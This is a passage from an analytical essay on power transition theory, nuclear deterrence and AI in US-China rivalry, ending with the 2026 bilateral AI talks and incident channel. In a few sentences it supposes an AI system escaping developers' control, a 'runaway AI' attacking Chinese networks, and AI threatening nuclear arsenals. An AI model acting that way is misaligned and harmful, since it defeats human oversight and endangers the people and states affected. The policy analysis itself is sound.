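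New alliances take time too. Britain took from 1902 to 1907 to reach its agreements with Japan, France and Russia. He and colleagues think many smaller and middle powers now prefer to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. This would make it harder for either to build a larger coalition quickly. Existing groups are still active on both sides. The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026) describes a November 2026 summit at which the Quad, a partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, launched maritime surveillance and AI projects. It also reports that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, was making his first formal state visit to China. North Korea is a treaty ally of China but adds little to its economic weight.

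### Do nuclear weapons make parity safe?

Many scholars think nuclear weapons have ended war between great powers, regardless of which has the larger economy. Organski and Kugler disagreed, and Kugler later developed the argument with the political scientist Frank Zagare. They held that deterrence works best when the dominant, satisfied state is also the stronger one, because it can threaten terrible punishment while risking only bearable harm to itself. At parity, carrying out the threat would be suicidal for both sides, so a dissatisfied challenger may doubt that its rival would do it.

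A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a challenger values the existing order at *q*, getting its way at 1, and nuclear war at −*N*. If it thinks its rival would respond to a challenge with nuclear war with probability *r*, challenging is worthwhile only if

*r* < (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *N*).

If nuclear war is twenty times as bad for a state as getting its way is good (*N* = 20), a satisfied state with *q* = 0.9 would challenge only if it put the chance of nuclear war below about 0.5%. A dissatisfied state with *q* = 0.3 would accept up to about 3.3%. Dissatisfaction therefore still matters under nuclear deterrence, as Kugler and Zagare claim, but even a very dissatisfied state should hold back if it thinks the risk is more than a few per cent.

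Economic parity does not appear in the formula, so it could matter only by changing *q* or *r*. Equal GDP seems unlikely to make either government doubt that the other would retaliate. Kugler and Zagare's case is stronger for parity in nuclear forces. Governments might also find a small conventional attack worth the risk because they do not expect it to lead to nuclear war. Critics of deterrence have long worried about this, and a war over Taiwan could start this way.

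Deterrence differs from the other conditions because the United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so faster growth from AI does not shorten the time available to acquire them. The two governments would still have to protect these weapons from any AI that threatened to find or disable them.

### What the Soviet case can show

Nuclear deterrence and power transition theory can both explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war with each other during the Cold War. By most Western estimates, the Soviet economy was never much more than about half the size of the American one, so power transition theory also predicted peace. The Cold War therefore doesn't prove that nuclear weapons keep the peace during a power transition, though people often cite it as proof.

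The US-Soviet case is more useful for testing Kugler and Zagare's claim about nuclear parity. The most dangerous crisis came in 1962, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. By the early 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal, and in 1972 the two governments signed their first agreement to limit strategic arms. Dangerous moments followed, but nuclear parity did not bring war, and it may have made arms control easier, since neither side had to accept inferiority. This is evidence against the claim, though it comes from only one pair of countries.

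The end of the Cold War may be the most relevant case. Between 1989 and 1991, the Soviet Union lost its allies in eastern Europe and then broke up. Its relative power fell faster than Britain's or Germany's had in any peacetime period. In the bargaining models, a rapidly declining state has a motive to attack, but Soviet leaders did not do so. He and colleagues treat this as a peaceful transition that gives hope for later ones.

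Nuclear weapons probably help to explain why the Soviet Union declined without a war between the great powers. However weak it became, no foreign government could invade it without risking destruction, so its leaders could accept decline without fearing for the country's survival. But they also faced an economic crisis at home, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to doubt the value of the system he led. A declining China or United States might have a more confident government. The Soviet case still shows that a very fast shift in power can pass without war when the declining state has a secure means of retaliation.

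### The argument for more peaceful transitions

He and colleagues, including T. V. Paul, a leading scholar of peaceful change, make a broader case that the present transition will be less violent than earlier ones. They expect the United States to keep declining in relative terms, and think nuclear deterrence will prevent a major war with China. They also argue that today's weapons favour defence, whereas European leaders before 1914 expected quick victories. Smaller states have more freedom to avoid taking sides, and great powers have alternatives to war, such as sanctions, export controls and contests within institutions.

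They think the most likely peaceful outcome is "peaceful coexistence", in which the great powers avoid war without agreeing on much else. A second possibility is an "adaptable concert", where large and regional powers manage problems together in changing groups. They note that earlier concerts grew out of victory in a major war, which is missing now. They expect a contested two-power system that need not last more than two decades, since India, Brazil and Indonesia will be catching up by 2050.

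Their claim about defence is less secure than the one about nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that European leaders before 1914 thought attackers had the advantage when defenders did, and today's leaders could make the same mistake about AI. They also accept that a "foolproof offensive capability" held by one great power or coalition could change their conclusion, but they consider this unlikely soon because advanced technology spreads quickly.

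Their argument depends most on the speed of AI here, because a rival that needed a year to copy a breakthrough might be too late if progress were several times faster. They also assume that ordinary growth rates will continue when they expect a third and fourth large economy to complicate the rivalry by 2050. If AI made a few countries grow by 20% or 30% a year, the contest between the United States and China could be over long before then.

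### Interdependence in AI

In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* (2025), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai accepts that AI intensifies competition between great powers over technology, rules and public opinion. But she argues that it also ties them together through shared supply chains, shared dangers from AI and an international community of researchers. She calls the result "symbiotic competition" and doubts that it will turn into pure confrontation.

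Shared dangers are probably the most durable of these ties. Neither government gains if a criminal group uses AI to attack hospitals, or if developers lose control of a system. The economic tie has weakened because the United States is deliberately cutting it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, because it is building its own chips.

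He and colleagues also warn that trade and technology wars are weakening the restraint that interdependence provides. Dependence on a rival can also cause conflict, since a government that expects to lose access to chips may want to secure them first. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 but still went to war.

### Where US and Chinese talks on AI stand

Washington and Beijing have started to discuss these shared dangers. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The visit also produced the phrase "strategic stability", which Allison had welcomed. But Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the two sides used it differently, with the White House presenting a package of practical deals and Beijing presenting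 a doctrine.

The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in terminology. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

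In a speech before the next summit, Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings and let each side warn the other quickly about serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

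Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, says that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. The rule would mean very little if one approval could cover thousands of automated strikes. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower and clearer principle, that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

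The incident channel could still be useful. If a runaway AI system attacked Chinese networks from American servers, a quick warning might stop Chinese leaders from treating it as an act of war. Governments can also set up such channels quickly, so this diplomacy could keep up with much faster growth. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Limits that each side can verify take longer. The first American and Soviet talks on strategic arms ran from November 1969 to May 1972, and they covered missiles, which are much easier to see than software.

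But the channel addresses missing information, not the commitment problem, because it would not stop either government from using a lasting AI lead against the other. Trump said after the summit that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The same report describes a joint declaration by China, Russia and the United States that repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won" and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks.

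The current calm between the United States and China also depends on their two presidents. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has about two years left in office. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November the United States proposed new tariffs of up to 20% on Chinese goods. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
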